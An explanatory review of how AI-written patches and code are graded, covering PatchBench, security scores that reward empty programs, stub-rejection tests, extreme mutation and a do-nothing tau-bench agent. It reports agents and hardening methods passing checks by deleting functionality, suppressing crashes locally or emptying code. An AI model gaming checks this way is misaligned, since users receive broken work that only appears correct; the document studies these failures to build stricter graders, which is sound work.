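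Finally, they wrote a *reference patch* for each task by hand, starting from the developers' fix. This step mattered because the crash grade can mislead people too. ARVO listed one change to the graphics library Skia as the fix for a memory error, but the change only altered the format of the fuzzer's inputs, so the saved input no longer triggered the crash. The researchers discarded tasks like this one and ended up with 213 tasks from 32 projects.

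PatchBench leaves out crashes whose cause lies on the stack. These made up about two thirds of SEC-bench, so PatchBench's failure rates are probably higher than those for crashes in general.

### The inputs and the four checks

For each task, Shen and colleagues generated new inputs in two ten-minute fuzzing runs. One run started from the original crashing input and followed its path through the program before branching off. The other explored the program more widely. They then ran every input on both the faulty program and the *reference program*, which contains the reference patch. Inputs that caused the reported crash only in the faulty program were added to the crashing set with the original input. Inputs that caused no sanitizer error in either program went into the benign set.

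The path-following run found most of the new crashing inputs, with a median of 33 per task compared with 4 from the wider run. It also produced benign inputs that pass through the code a patch is likely to change, where any damage is most likely to show.

An agent solves a task if its patched program passes four checks:

1. *Security:* no input in the crashing set causes a sanitizer error. The program may either reject the input or process it.
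2. *Sanitizer errors on benign inputs:* no input in the benign set causes one.
3. *Output:* on every benign input, the program produces the same output as the reference program.
4. *Unit tests:* the program passes every project test that the reference program passes.

The last three make up what the researchers call semantic validation. Checks 1 and 2 look only for memory and arithmetic errors, so they are generic. Checks 3 and 4 depend on what the program is for. In the notation of pre- and postconditions, check 3 uses the reference program in place of a written postcondition:

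for every benign x, output(patched, x) = output(reference, x)

"Output" here means what the program produced, such as decoded values, parsed objects or the contents of files. The researchers ran the reference program three times and dropped any input whose output varied. They compared final outputs because two correct programs can differ internally, whereas the earlier benchmark AutoPatchBench compares the internal state of functions.

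Each agent received the source code, the sanitizer report, the crashing input, and commands to compile the program and run that input again. The instructions called for a patch that fixed the root cause and worked correctly, but the supplied commands could only show whether the program compiled and still crashed on that input.

### What the checks found

The table shows the percentage of the 213 tasks each agent passed. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck are the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition in automatic bug finding and repair. OpenHands is open-source agent software that works with many models.

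| Agent | Original crash | All crashing inputs | Semantic validation | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
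| Buttercup | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 48.8 | 60.6 | 31.5 |
| RoboDuck | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Average | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but solved 45.3%, so the usual grade, which checks only the original crash, overstated their success by a factor of 1.83. About 17 points of the difference come from patches that still crashed on related inputs. The other 20 or so come from patches that stopped every known crash but failed semantic validation, so a grader that tested all the known crashing inputs would still have accepted an incorrect program in about one task in five.

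Pass rates varied widely across the semantic checks. On benign inputs, 95.7% of patches passed the sanitizer check, but only 75.5% passed the output check, and 79.9% passed the unit tests. Since only 4.3% of patches failed the sanitizer check and 24.5% failed the output check, the sanitizer can have caught less than a fifth of the patches that gave wrong outputs. At least 20% of the patched programs therefore ran cleanly on every benign input but gave a wrong output on at least one.

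These figures don't measure how badly each program was broken. A program fails if it produces even one wrong output, so the 24.5% includes programs that mishandle a single unusual file as well as programs that lost a whole feature. Some of the wrong outputs came from the original fault, which the patch had failed to repair, rather than from new damage.

To test the value of the output check, Shen and colleagues removed it and kept the others. The average solve rate rose by 8.1 points, to 53.4%. The rise is much smaller than 24.5 points because about two thirds of the patches that failed the output check also failed another check. The rise ranged from 4.7 points for RoboDuck to 11.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5. For Codex, it amounted to 18 patches. The researchers read all 18 and found them all faulty, so at least in this sample, the output check had not rejected a good patch for a harmless difference.

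The crash grade reverses the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as described earlier, and also hides differences between agents. Four agents stopped between 96.2% and 98.1% of the original crashes but solved anywhere from 42.3% to 59.2% of the tasks. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranked fourth by crashes stopped and eighth by tasks solved.

Some of the low scores reflect missing patches. Buttercup failed to find the relevant code in 23.5% of tasks and so wrote no patch, and RoboDuck lets the model end a run when it isn't confident. The spending limit explains little of the low scores. It was $5 per task in the main runs ($20 for Atlantis, which runs four agents at once), and raising it to $25 increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks.

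Some faulty patches pass even the full set of checks. The researchers reviewed accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's left the cause of the crash partly unfixed. These patches changed the program's state in ways that no input in the sets exposed. Codex had about nine such patches, and removing them would lower its solve rate to about 55%.

### How the patches fail

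The most common failure was adding a local check near the line in the crash report, such as a bounds check or an early return. This accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed validation, and 47 of the 87 from Claude Code. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged a list just before the line that overflowed it. This fixed that overflow, but other crashing inputs carried the same bad values into different lists further on.

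A case from SEC-bench shows how a local check can turn a crash into a wrong answer. mruby, a small version of Ruby, has a compiler that translates a program into instructions and a virtual machine that runs them. Both must follow the same rule for passing function arguments: up to 14 go separately, while 15 or more go packed into one array. Because of a wrong constant, the compiler sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the array, which caused an out-of-bounds read.

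The developers corrected the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check that the first argument is an array. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines that read arguments lack this check and can still crash. The compiler still produces the wrong instructions, so if the user's first argument is an array, it passes the new check and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it were the complete argument list. The program then continues with the wrong arguments and reports no error.

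Some patches stop every known crash but leave or create wrong behaviour because the agent never found the cause. In Assimp, a library that loads 3D models, a loop skipped invalid faces without advancing its counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but changed the number of faces in the loaded model. In 15 of the 18 Codex patches that only the output check caught, the agent had also failed to find the cause.

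Agents also deleted the code that crashed, which is one of the seven patterns of useless code described earlier. Sometimes that is the right repair, such as when a program frees the same memory twice and the patch removes the second free. But in nDPI, a library that identifies the type of traffic on a network, Buttercup avoided an overflow by deleting the entire block that extracts information from encrypted TLS connections. The patch prevents the overflow because the program never copies the data, but nDPI can no longer extract that information.

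The remaining failure is a check so broad that it rejects valid input. Shen and colleagues saw this less often, because agents' checks were usually too narrow. Le and colleagues illustrate it with a PHP bug in which `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the code treated a value that wasn't text as text. They compare the developers' patch with a more defensive one that raises an error unless both arguments are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept by converting the text to a number. The developers added a test for this call with their fix, and the defensive patch fails it.

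### Patches that people checked by hand

Graders can also find bad patches without a reference program. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (Shehada, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents RGym, a system for testing repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Many kernel crashes depend on timing, so RGym runs the programs that trigger the crash on 26 virtual machines for ten minutes. This is an unusually thorough crash check, but RGym doesn't test whether the kernel still works correctly.

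The researchers compared 31 patches written by GPT-4o with the developers' fixes. They judged ten plausibly correct because these followed the same logic as the real fix. Seven changed the right functions but missed the cause, and the other 14 prevented the crash but had little in common with the real fix. Similar proportions had been reported for CrashFixer, a more complex and much more expensive repair system. The sample is small and the model is old. Judging a patch wrong by this comparison is also less certain than seeing it fail a test, since a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still work. The study is therefore better evidence that the crash check accepts doubtful patches than that 14 of the 31 broke the kernel.

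A larger sample comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Most of the 63 faults in the final were new ones that the organisers had written into real C and Java projects. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later ran two simpler agents on these faults, Claude Code and a basic search-and-patch agent called MultiRetrieval. Automatic checks tested whether each patched project compiled, no longer crashed on the original input and passed its functional tests. Two experts then examined the patches that passed and found that 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval were wrong.

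Some of these patches changed what the program does. One patch to an image library produced wrong colours along edges. Another was supposed to stop a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder, but it also rewrote the links inside legitimate archives. In a third, an extra `break` made part of the program's encoding logic unreachable. In fixes for hangs, a common mistake was to put a fixed limit on the number of loop iterations without fixing the cause of the endless loop. Such a patch would pass a termination check, but the limit may cut off legitimate work.

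Zhang and colleagues found that the better systems in the competition produced a smaller share of wrong patches, at 16% to 21% for the finalists with high accuracy. These finalists commonly tried several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review the patch. One finalist, Shellphish, had no wrong patches, which the researchers attribute partly to strict filtering and partly to the faults it happened to patch.

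Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the experiment with ten newer combinations of agent and model, and the team read all 630 resulting patches. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 faults, up from 33 for Claude Code a year earlier. Of the patches that passed the automatic checks, about 20% were still wrong for the best combinations and about 40% for the weakest.

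Altered or broken behaviour was the most common problem among the 145 wrong patches, with 55 entries. For example, several agents correctly checked for a missing value but then returned early, skipping the rest of the function. Suppressing the symptom came next, with 38. The team also had a model choose between patches from several agents, and its choices generally matched or beat the best single agent. Giving the model three candidates produced the best average result.

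Reviewing patches by hand takes time. Zhang and colleagues spent about $120 on model fees for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, then a person-week checking the patches from each.

### Why another study found the opposite

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) reports that AI patches mostly preserve function but fail on security. A Gemini Flash model wrote 319 patches for 64 security faults in Java programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.832 for functionality and 0.251 for security. Thirty-three patches passed every functional test but left the program open to attack, while only one stopped the attack but failed a functional test.

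The scoring explains part of the contrast. The functionality score is the share of tests that a patch passes, so a program that fails one test in a thousand scores 0.999, which was the median. PatchBench would count that program as a failure. By that stricter rule, 112 of the 319 patches (35%) preserved function, 80 (25%) stopped the attack, and 164 did neither. The patches still did worse on security than on functionality, but the gap is much smaller than the averages suggest.

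The tests also exercised different parts of the programs. A project's test suite covers the whole program, and most of its tests have nothing to do with the lines a patch changes. PatchBench's benign inputs were chosen to run code near the fault. A patch that damages only that code could score well on the Java tests and fail PatchBench's output check.

The studies also differed in what the model could see and do. Al-Maamari gave it the code and the name of the weakness, and accepted its first answer. It couldn't see the attack or run anything. PatchBench's agents had the crashing input and could keep editing until the crash stopped. Such an agent will rarely submit a patch that fails on the original input, so its mistakes have to show up in related crashes or in the program's behaviour.

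The success of a repair also depends on the type of fault. A guard at the right line will usually stop a particular memory error, regardless of its effect on the rest of the program. A flaw in permissions or input validation can't be fixed this way, because the repair depends on what the application should allow. None of the 40 patches for input-validation faults in Al-Maamari's study stopped the attack, although 95% of them compiled. The model did best on infinite loops, where 45% of the patches were fully correct. An infinite loop violates a generic property, so recognising one requires little knowledge of the application.

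Other results suggest that the type of fault matters even when agents do the repairs. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of agent and model on 41 faults where an attack works through a language model, for example by getting it to write a harmful database query. Depending on the agent, 27% to 44% of the failed attempts kept the program working but left it open to attack, while only 11% to 25% stopped the attack but broke the program. In one attempt of the latter kind, the agent blocked the dangerous database command `ATTACH` by searching queries for the word, which also blocked harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. The security company 1Password reports that 54% of AI patches in its own research failed to fix the fault, added a new one or both, and that 20% of the successful fixes changed the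 application's logic.

Crash patches also look less secure when someone attacks them again. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that treats each accepted patch as a new target. In tests on 101 faults in C, C++ and Java programs, it bypassed accepted patches in 41% of runs. The 17 points lost to related crashing inputs on PatchBench are the same kind of failure. Crash patches therefore look secure partly because they are tested on the one input the agent already had.

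Le and colleagues found some direct evidence that giving an agent access to a check improves its score on that check more than it improves the code. They gave an agent instructions for building and testing each project so it could try out its changes. In C and C++ projects, its patches then stopped the crash about 20% more often, but they did no better on the tests that developers had written for their own fixes.

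## Security scores that count empty programs as secure

Newly written code comes with no crashing input to rerun, so researchers who want to know how secure it is usually scan it for vulnerabilities. Many use a *static analyser*, which reads source code without running it and reports lines that match known dangerous patterns. Others use a model checker such as ESBMC, which checks C and C++ programs in much the same way as CBMC. The score is usually the share of programs in which the tool finds nothing:

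security score = 1 − (flagged programs / all programs)

An empty program gives the tool nothing to flag, so it counts as secure. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and the tool flags 60, for a score of 40%. If the model had left 30 of those 60 empty, its score would be 70%.

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, graded seven models on a score like this. They run a security company, and their tool looks for risky constructs such as this line of C, which requests memory for `n` whole numbers:

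```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

A solver then looks for an `n` so large that the multiplication overflows and the program gets too little memory. The grade depends only on the share of programs with a finding. A share below 10% earns an A and 60% or more earns an F, so a model that answered all 500 prompts with an empty function would have got an A. GPT-4o got an F with 62.4%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got a D with 48.4%.

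### What the largest formal study left out

In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) ran the tool ESBMC on 331,000 C programs written by nine models and found at least 62.07% of them vulnerable. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool's development, lists memory safety, arithmetic overflow and failed assertions as the properties it checks. Tihanyi and colleagues kept only programs that compile, but they didn't test whether a program did what its prompt asked. They treat correctness as a separate question, which other benchmarks already cover.

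The omission has little effect on the main figure, since a program that fails a generic check is faulty whatever its task. But the remaining 38% isn't the share of good programs, because an empty `main` compiles and has no violations. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 wrote a program that adds two numbers, and ESBMC reports a possible overflow in the sum and two more faults in the calls that read the input. An empty program would get a better label than this one, even though this one adds ordinary numbers correctly.

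Model checkers can also report violations outside the code being graded. *Decalage* (2026) applied ESBMC to C++ functions written by small models, and in one set, 96 of 123 violations were in ESBMC's own simplified version of the C++ library. That figure may not apply to C. *Decalage* also checked only code it had already classed as usable, a sensible order because it removes empty programs first. Different tools also flag different programs. In *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), only about 7% of the programs flagged by either ESBMC or sanitizers were flagged by both.

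### Hardening methods that delete the risky code

Empty programs become a bigger problem when researchers use the security score as a target. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), later published as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, tested four methods for making models write safer code. SVEN and SafeCoder train models on vulnerable and secure examples. CodeGuard+ changes how the model chooses each next piece of text, and PromSec rewrites the prompt until the static analyser Bandit reports no security issues.

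Earlier evaluations typically measured security on one set of tasks and function on another. Most of the security tasks had no unit tests, and most of the functional tasks were too simple for vulnerabilities to be likely. Dai and colleagues scored security and function on the same programs, using three static analysers and 2,341 Python tasks with unit tests.

One task asked for a function that creates files containing random numbers. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a version that passed all the unit tests but used a folder name from outside the program without checking it, so an attacker could make it write files in the wrong place. With CodeGuard+ applied, the same model produced only the imports and the function declaration, which removed the vulnerability but left no code to create the files.

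This was a common outcome. On BigCodeBench, one of the two task sets, the same model had written 146 programs that worked but contained a flagged vulnerability. In 183 cases, one of the four methods cleared the flag on one of these programs but broke the program. The researchers read all 183 and found that in 143, the method had simply removed the vulnerable code. The methods also broke programs that had worked and had no flags. PromSec turned 155 of these 222 programs into ones that didn't work but still counted as secure.

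On the same tasks, PromSec raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's security score, as measured by Bandit, from 75.4% to 84.7%. But the share of programs that passed all their unit tests fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and the share that passed the tests and all three analysers fell from 32.2% to 24.5%, so the model wrote secure, working code less often. For GPT-4o, the combined share fell by about two points. CodeGuard+ raised the combined share for two models, although the researchers had told CodeGuard+ which weaknesses to avoid.

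Even the combined measure is probably too generous, because static analysers miss many vulnerabilities. In a sample checked by hand, 21 programs were vulnerable. CodeQL, the analyser that most earlier studies relied on, found 2 of them, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9.

### How much of the fall comes from broken code

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) report much larger falls. They checked the output of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec with CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and unit tests of both function and security. SVEN's score fell from 66.3% under CodeQL alone to 7.0% when a program had to pass every check. SafeCoder's fell from 64.8% to 10.2%. The paper gives SafeCoder's CodeQL score as 54.6%, but that is its Bandit score.

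The two combined scores can't be right either. Only 5.8% of SVEN's outputs and 3.0% of SafeCoder's passed the unit tests, and adding more judges can't increase the number of programs that pass, so the true combined scores can't be higher than these unit-test figures, which are the better guide.

The drop could come from programs that don't run or from programs that run but have a fault CodeQL missed. The published totals limit how much each could contribute. For SVEN, 46.0% of the expected outputs were programs that didn't run, while CodeQL flagged 13.1%. Even if none of the flagged programs ran, at least 32.9% of the expected outputs were programs that didn't run but that CodeQL counted as secure. The same calculation gives the ranges below, in percentage points of expected outputs.

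| Method | Secure by CodeQL | Pass unit tests | Counted secure but don't run | Counted secure, run, but fail a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3 | 5.8 | 32.9–46.0 | 14.5–27.6 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 3.0 | 28.4–37.0 | 24.8–33.4 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 13.3 | 58.5–60.0 | 25.2–26.7 |

Broken code thus accounts for between about half and three quarters of SVEN's fall, roughly half of SafeCoder's and about 70% of PromSec's. Better detection of vulnerabilities accounts for at most the share in the last column, and probably less, because that column also includes programs that ran safely but gave a wrong answer.

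Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers disproportionately label broken code as secure, but the totals don't show that CodeQL was more likely to pass broken code than working code. It passed most of the broken programs, including at least 71% of SVEN's and 97% of PromSec's, and most of the other programs too.

Not all the broken programs were empty. In one task, PromSec was supposed to produce a function called `create_private_key` but produced a short script that creates a key and prints it. The tests failed because the function didn't exist. A programmer could fix that in a minute. In another task, the code crashed immediately because it called a method that its input didn't have. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all judged that program secure.

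### Scoring function and security together

The remedy is to count a program only if it passes both functional and security tests. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this joint score, partly because a model could otherwise avoid vulnerabilities by writing code that does nothing. It has 119 tasks in five programming languages. Each task comes with functional tests and with security tests that run the program and check for insecure behaviour. Each also has a secure reference solution that passes both sets of tests and an insecure one that passes only the functional tests.

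Suppose a model writes 100 programs for one task, and the security oracle passes any program that does nothing. The table compares the original programs with the results of changing them in three ways.

| Programs | Work and secure | Work but insecure | Broken, pass security | Broken, fail security | Security score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 65% | 40% |
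| Empty the 30 insecure ones that work | 40 | 0 | 55 | 5 | 95% | 40% |
| Repair 15 of those 30 | 55 | 15 | 25 | 5 | 80% | 55% |
| Empty all 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The security score ranks emptying programs above repairing them. The joint score rises only for the repairs.

Separate scores for function and security can't replace it, even when both come from the same programs. If a share f of programs work and a share s pass the security oracle, the joint score j can lie anywhere in this range:

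max(0, f + s − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(f, s)

In the original set, f is 70% and s is 65%, so the joint score could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. To find the exact score, the grader has to record both results for each program.

CWEval calls the share of programs that work func@1 and the joint score func-sec@1. It also reports the chance that at least one of k attempts passes both oracles. If b of n sampled programs pass both, the estimate for a task is:

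func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With 40 good programs out of 100, the score is 40% for one attempt and 99.6% for ten. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten attempts are good.

SafeCoder lowered CodeLlama-7B's joint score on CWEval from 13.8% to 7.4%, because it halved the share of programs that worked, from 30.8% to 15.4%. Among the programs that worked, the secure share hardly changed, rising from 45% to 48%. SafeCoder's developers, using separate benchmarks for security and function, had reported much more secure code with no loss of function. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether, which a functional benchmark made up of other kinds of task wouldn't reveal.

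### When the security test is a real attack

Functional tests are still needed when live attacks replace the static analyser, because an application that nobody can reach is safe from those attacks. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) uses BaxBench, a benchmark that starts each generated web application and tries to break into it.

The researchers ran an analyser called Semgrep while the models were writing code and gave them its warnings. Semgrep flagged the network address 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from outside the machine. The task required this address so that the tests could reach the application. The prompt included an instruction to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, but the models removed the address in 79 of 83 cases where the original application had worked.

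The warnings reduced the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that were broken into, from 32.1% to 22.2%. They also reduced the share of applications that worked, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the joint score fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

Warnings can help when they agree with the task. On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because analysers flag typical solutions, the same model's joint score rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. Another AI model judged both function and security. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, did worse on RiskyPy with a different method that revises finished programs until Semgrep reports nothing. The share of programs with a Semgrep warning fell from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52.0% of the final programs had no warning and didn't work.

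### How current models score

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran CWEval on 32 models that seven developers released between February 2024 and August 2026. They left out Claude because an earlier study had covered it. Each model attempted every task 100 times, and the prompts didn't mention security.

The joint score for a single attempt, func-sec@1, rose between every developer's first and newest flagship models. The gap between func@1 and func-sec@1 is the share of programs that work but are insecure. OpenAI's gap narrowed from 30 points for GPT-4o to 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's barely changed, because its models' two scores rose at a similar rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs passed the functional tests 94% of the time, but only about 66% also passed the security oracle, a gap of 28 points.

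Only 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs failed the functional tests, so empty programs can't be common when a strong model is just trying to do the task. Most of its failures on the joint score come from insecure code. The broken programs in the earlier studies came mainly from weaker models, or from methods that push a model to satisfy an analyser. A model that wrote only empty programs would have a gap of zero, so the gap should still be reported next to the joint score, as it is in this study.

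## Adding tests, and checking that the tests reject a stub

Tests provide the functional half of a joint score. Each test covers only one input, but it uses information about the task, and very little of that information is enough to reject a stub.

Suppose a stub always returns the same answer, and this answer is correct with probability p on a randomly chosen test. If the tests are independent, the stub passes all k of them with this probability:

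pᵏ

The stub does best by returning the commonest answer, so the table uses the probability of that answer as p.

| p | Passes 5 tests | Passes 20 tests | Tests needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | 7 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% | 13 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 459 |

For `total`, p is usually close to zero because two random texts rarely have the same sum, so one ordinary test is normally enough. The bottom row fits a function such as a fraud detector, where `false` is nearly always right because nearly every payment is legitimate. Twenty randomly chosen payments would probably all be legitimate.

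Choosing the tests is better than drawing them at random. Two tests with different expected answers reject every constant program, whatever p is. The tests for a fraud detector therefore need to include at least one fraudulent payment.

Low pass rates also add up over many tasks. If a model trains on 10,000 tasks, each with 20 tests and a p of 0.7, the stub will get full marks on about eight of them.

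### When more tests don't help

The formula underestimates how often a stub passes when the tests for a task resemble each other. Suppose every test has the same answer on half the tasks, and the most common answer has probability 0.4 on the other half. The average p is still 0.7, but the stub passes all 20 tests on half the tasks rather than the 0.08% the formula gives.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `relu`, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A stub that always returns zero would pass a test on a thousand random negative inputs, because the correct answer is zero for all of them.

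A test can't reject a stub if it expects the answer the stub returns. Stubs typically return zero, an empty list or a success with no content, and a test might reasonably expect any of these. For `total`, testing that an empty text gives `Ok(0)` is useful because a real attempt could get this wrong, but the stub passes. A test that checks only that a call raises no error repeats the panic-freedom check on one input.

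A test that accepts a stub can still look thorough. In *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) describe a small class that stores a number, initially 0. The test calls `add(6)` and then checks that the stored number is even. If `add` has an empty body, the number stays at 0, which is also even, so the test passes. Yet the test runs every line of the class, so a coverage tool would report 100%.

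### Submitting stubs to the grader

A simple way to find these weaknesses is to submit useless programs on purpose. Four kinds cover most cases:

1. *An empty body*, or an empty patch in a repair task.
2. *A constant*, such as zero, an empty string or the commonest expected answer.
3. *The input returned unchanged*, which can pass tests of sorting, formatting or data cleaning if the test data is already in order.
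4. *A reject-everything version*, which returns an error for every input and so passes any test that expects an error.

For each kind of stub, the developer reports the share of tasks on which the grader accepts it. If the grader accepts a stub on a task, that task needs another test, unless the stub is a correct solution. The developer should also submit a correct program, since a grader that rejects everything would get a perfect result on the stubs.

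The table shows how four tests of `total` would treat three stubs. `total` takes text and must return a number, so a stub can't return its input unchanged. As the closest equivalent, the middle stub returns the number on the first line, or an error if that line has no number.

| Test | Expected | Always `Ok(0)` | First number | Always an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | `Ok(0)` | passes | fails | fails |
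| Line `7` | `Ok(7)` | fails | passes | fails |
| Lines `2`, `3` | `Ok(5)` | fails | fails | fails |
| Lines `2`, `x`, `3` | error | fails | fails | passes |

Only the test with the lines `2` and `3` rejects all three stubs, but the last test is still needed to catch swallowed errors.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, applied a stricter version of this procedure to the official graders of several benchmarks. They submitted attempts that did nothing, *near-misses* (such as a correct solution with one step missing), and harmless variations that a fair grader should accept. On some benchmarks, they also deleted one check at a time from the grader to see whether any submission revealed that it was missing, and repeated every run three times.

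Most of the graders rejected the do-nothing attempts. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues. On 138 of the 140 tasks the researchers tried from it, the grader rejected both an empty patch and, where they could build one, a correct patch with one of its added lines removed. On the other two, the verdicts varied between runs. The graders for another 72 tasks, from two benchmarks of command-line work, all rejected the attempt that did nothing. SWE-bench guards against empty patches by including in every task at least one test that the original code fails.

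Graders accepted nearly complete programs more often than stubs. Zhang and colleagues consider DeepSWE's hand-written graders the strongest they examined, yet on 36 of 106 tasks these graders gave full marks to a correct patch with one block of changes removed. Rejecting stubs is therefore a minimum requirement, and a grader that meets it may still accept incomplete programs.

### Extreme mutation and pseudo-tested methods

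Software engineers used a version of this procedure, called *mutation testing*, long before AI wrote much code. A tool makes a small change to a program, such as turning a `+` into a `-`, and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they may have missed a fault, though some changes have no effect on what the program does. The method also needs many runs.

Niedermayr and colleagues made a much larger change, which became known as *extreme mutation*. They removed the whole body of a method (in Java, a function that belongs to a class). If the method returned nothing, they left it empty. If it returned a number, a truth value or a string, they made two replacements that returned different constants, such as 0 and 1. They called a method *pseudo-tested* if the tests ran it but still passed with every replacement.

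All 14 of the Java projects studied had pseudo-tested methods. In projects with unit tests, which check small pieces of code, an average of 11.41% of the methods analysed were pseudo-tested. In projects with system tests, which run the whole program, the average was 35.48%, and individual projects ranged from 6.4% to 71.4%. System tests run many methods at once and often compare only an end result, such as a report or a log file, so a method's code can be removed without changing anything they check.

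In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018), Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues repeated the experiment on 21 Java projects. Of 28,808 methods, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a similar median of 10.1% from a study of 19 projects.

These figures understate how much code a stub could replace. They leave out methods that no test runs, and they count a method only if the tests pass with every replacement tried, though a stub needs just one constant that passes. But when Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 pseudo-tested methods with developers from three projects, the developers thought only 30 were worth more testing.

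Some of the tests had simple mistakes. In the library Apache Commons IO, one class copies data to two outputs, and its test checked only that the outputs were equal. With an empty `write` method, both outputs were empty, so the test passed. A test in Apache Commons Codec called a method on several pairs of words and never checked the results. When the researchers added the missing check, they found that one pair was wrong. In Apache Commons Collections, a test was meant to confirm that an unsupported operation raised an exception, but it also passed if the operation did nothing.

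Developers can automate this kind of check with Descartes, which Vera-Pérez and colleagues built to add extreme mutation to the Java tool PITest. *Descartes* (2018) presents the tool as a compromise between measuring coverage, which takes little computation but doesn't measure what the tests check, and ordinary mutation testing, which takes a lot.

The Rust equivalent is cargo-mutants, whose early documentation credits Descartes as its inspiration. It chooses constants by return type, according to its *Generating mutants* page. For `total`, it would try `Ok(0)` and `Ok(1)`, but would try the reject-everything version only if the developer had configured an error value. It also makes smaller changes, such as swapping operators, and skips functions marked `unsafe`. If no test fails, cargo-mutants reports the change as "missed", although the changed program may be equivalent to the original.

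A developer can check a grader for AI-written code by running such a tool on the reference solution with the grader's tests. The main drawback is the computing time, since the tests run again for each replacement. Niedermayr and colleagues needed a few hours for a medium-sized project.

### The agent that did nothing

For some tasks, doing nothing leaves the system in the right state. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up and change bookings or orders. The grader compares the final database with the expected one and, on some tasks, checks the agent's messages for required information. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, leaving the database unchanged.

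Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench*. Its airline score was higher than the 35% they cite for a GPT-4o agent, but lower than the 42.0% that the *τ-bench* project page lists for one, so the ranking depends on which result one uses.

A do-nothing baseline also makes other scores harder to interpret. Let b be the share of tasks that the do-nothing agent passes and s the score of a real agent. The real agent's score on the remaining tasks, r, lies in this range:

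max(0, (s − b) / (1 − b)) ≤ r ≤ min(1, s / (1 − b))

With s at 35% and b at 38%, r could be anything from 0% to 56%. The overall score therefore doesn't show whether the GPT-4o agent could change a single booking correctly, but separate scores for the two groups of tasks would.

Several groups have since revised the benchmark:

- Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks warns that 24 of the 50 have known problems, including wrong answer keys and answers that contradict the airline's policy. A cleaned version keeps the other 26.
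- τ-bench's developers released a successor, τ²-bench, with fixes to the code.
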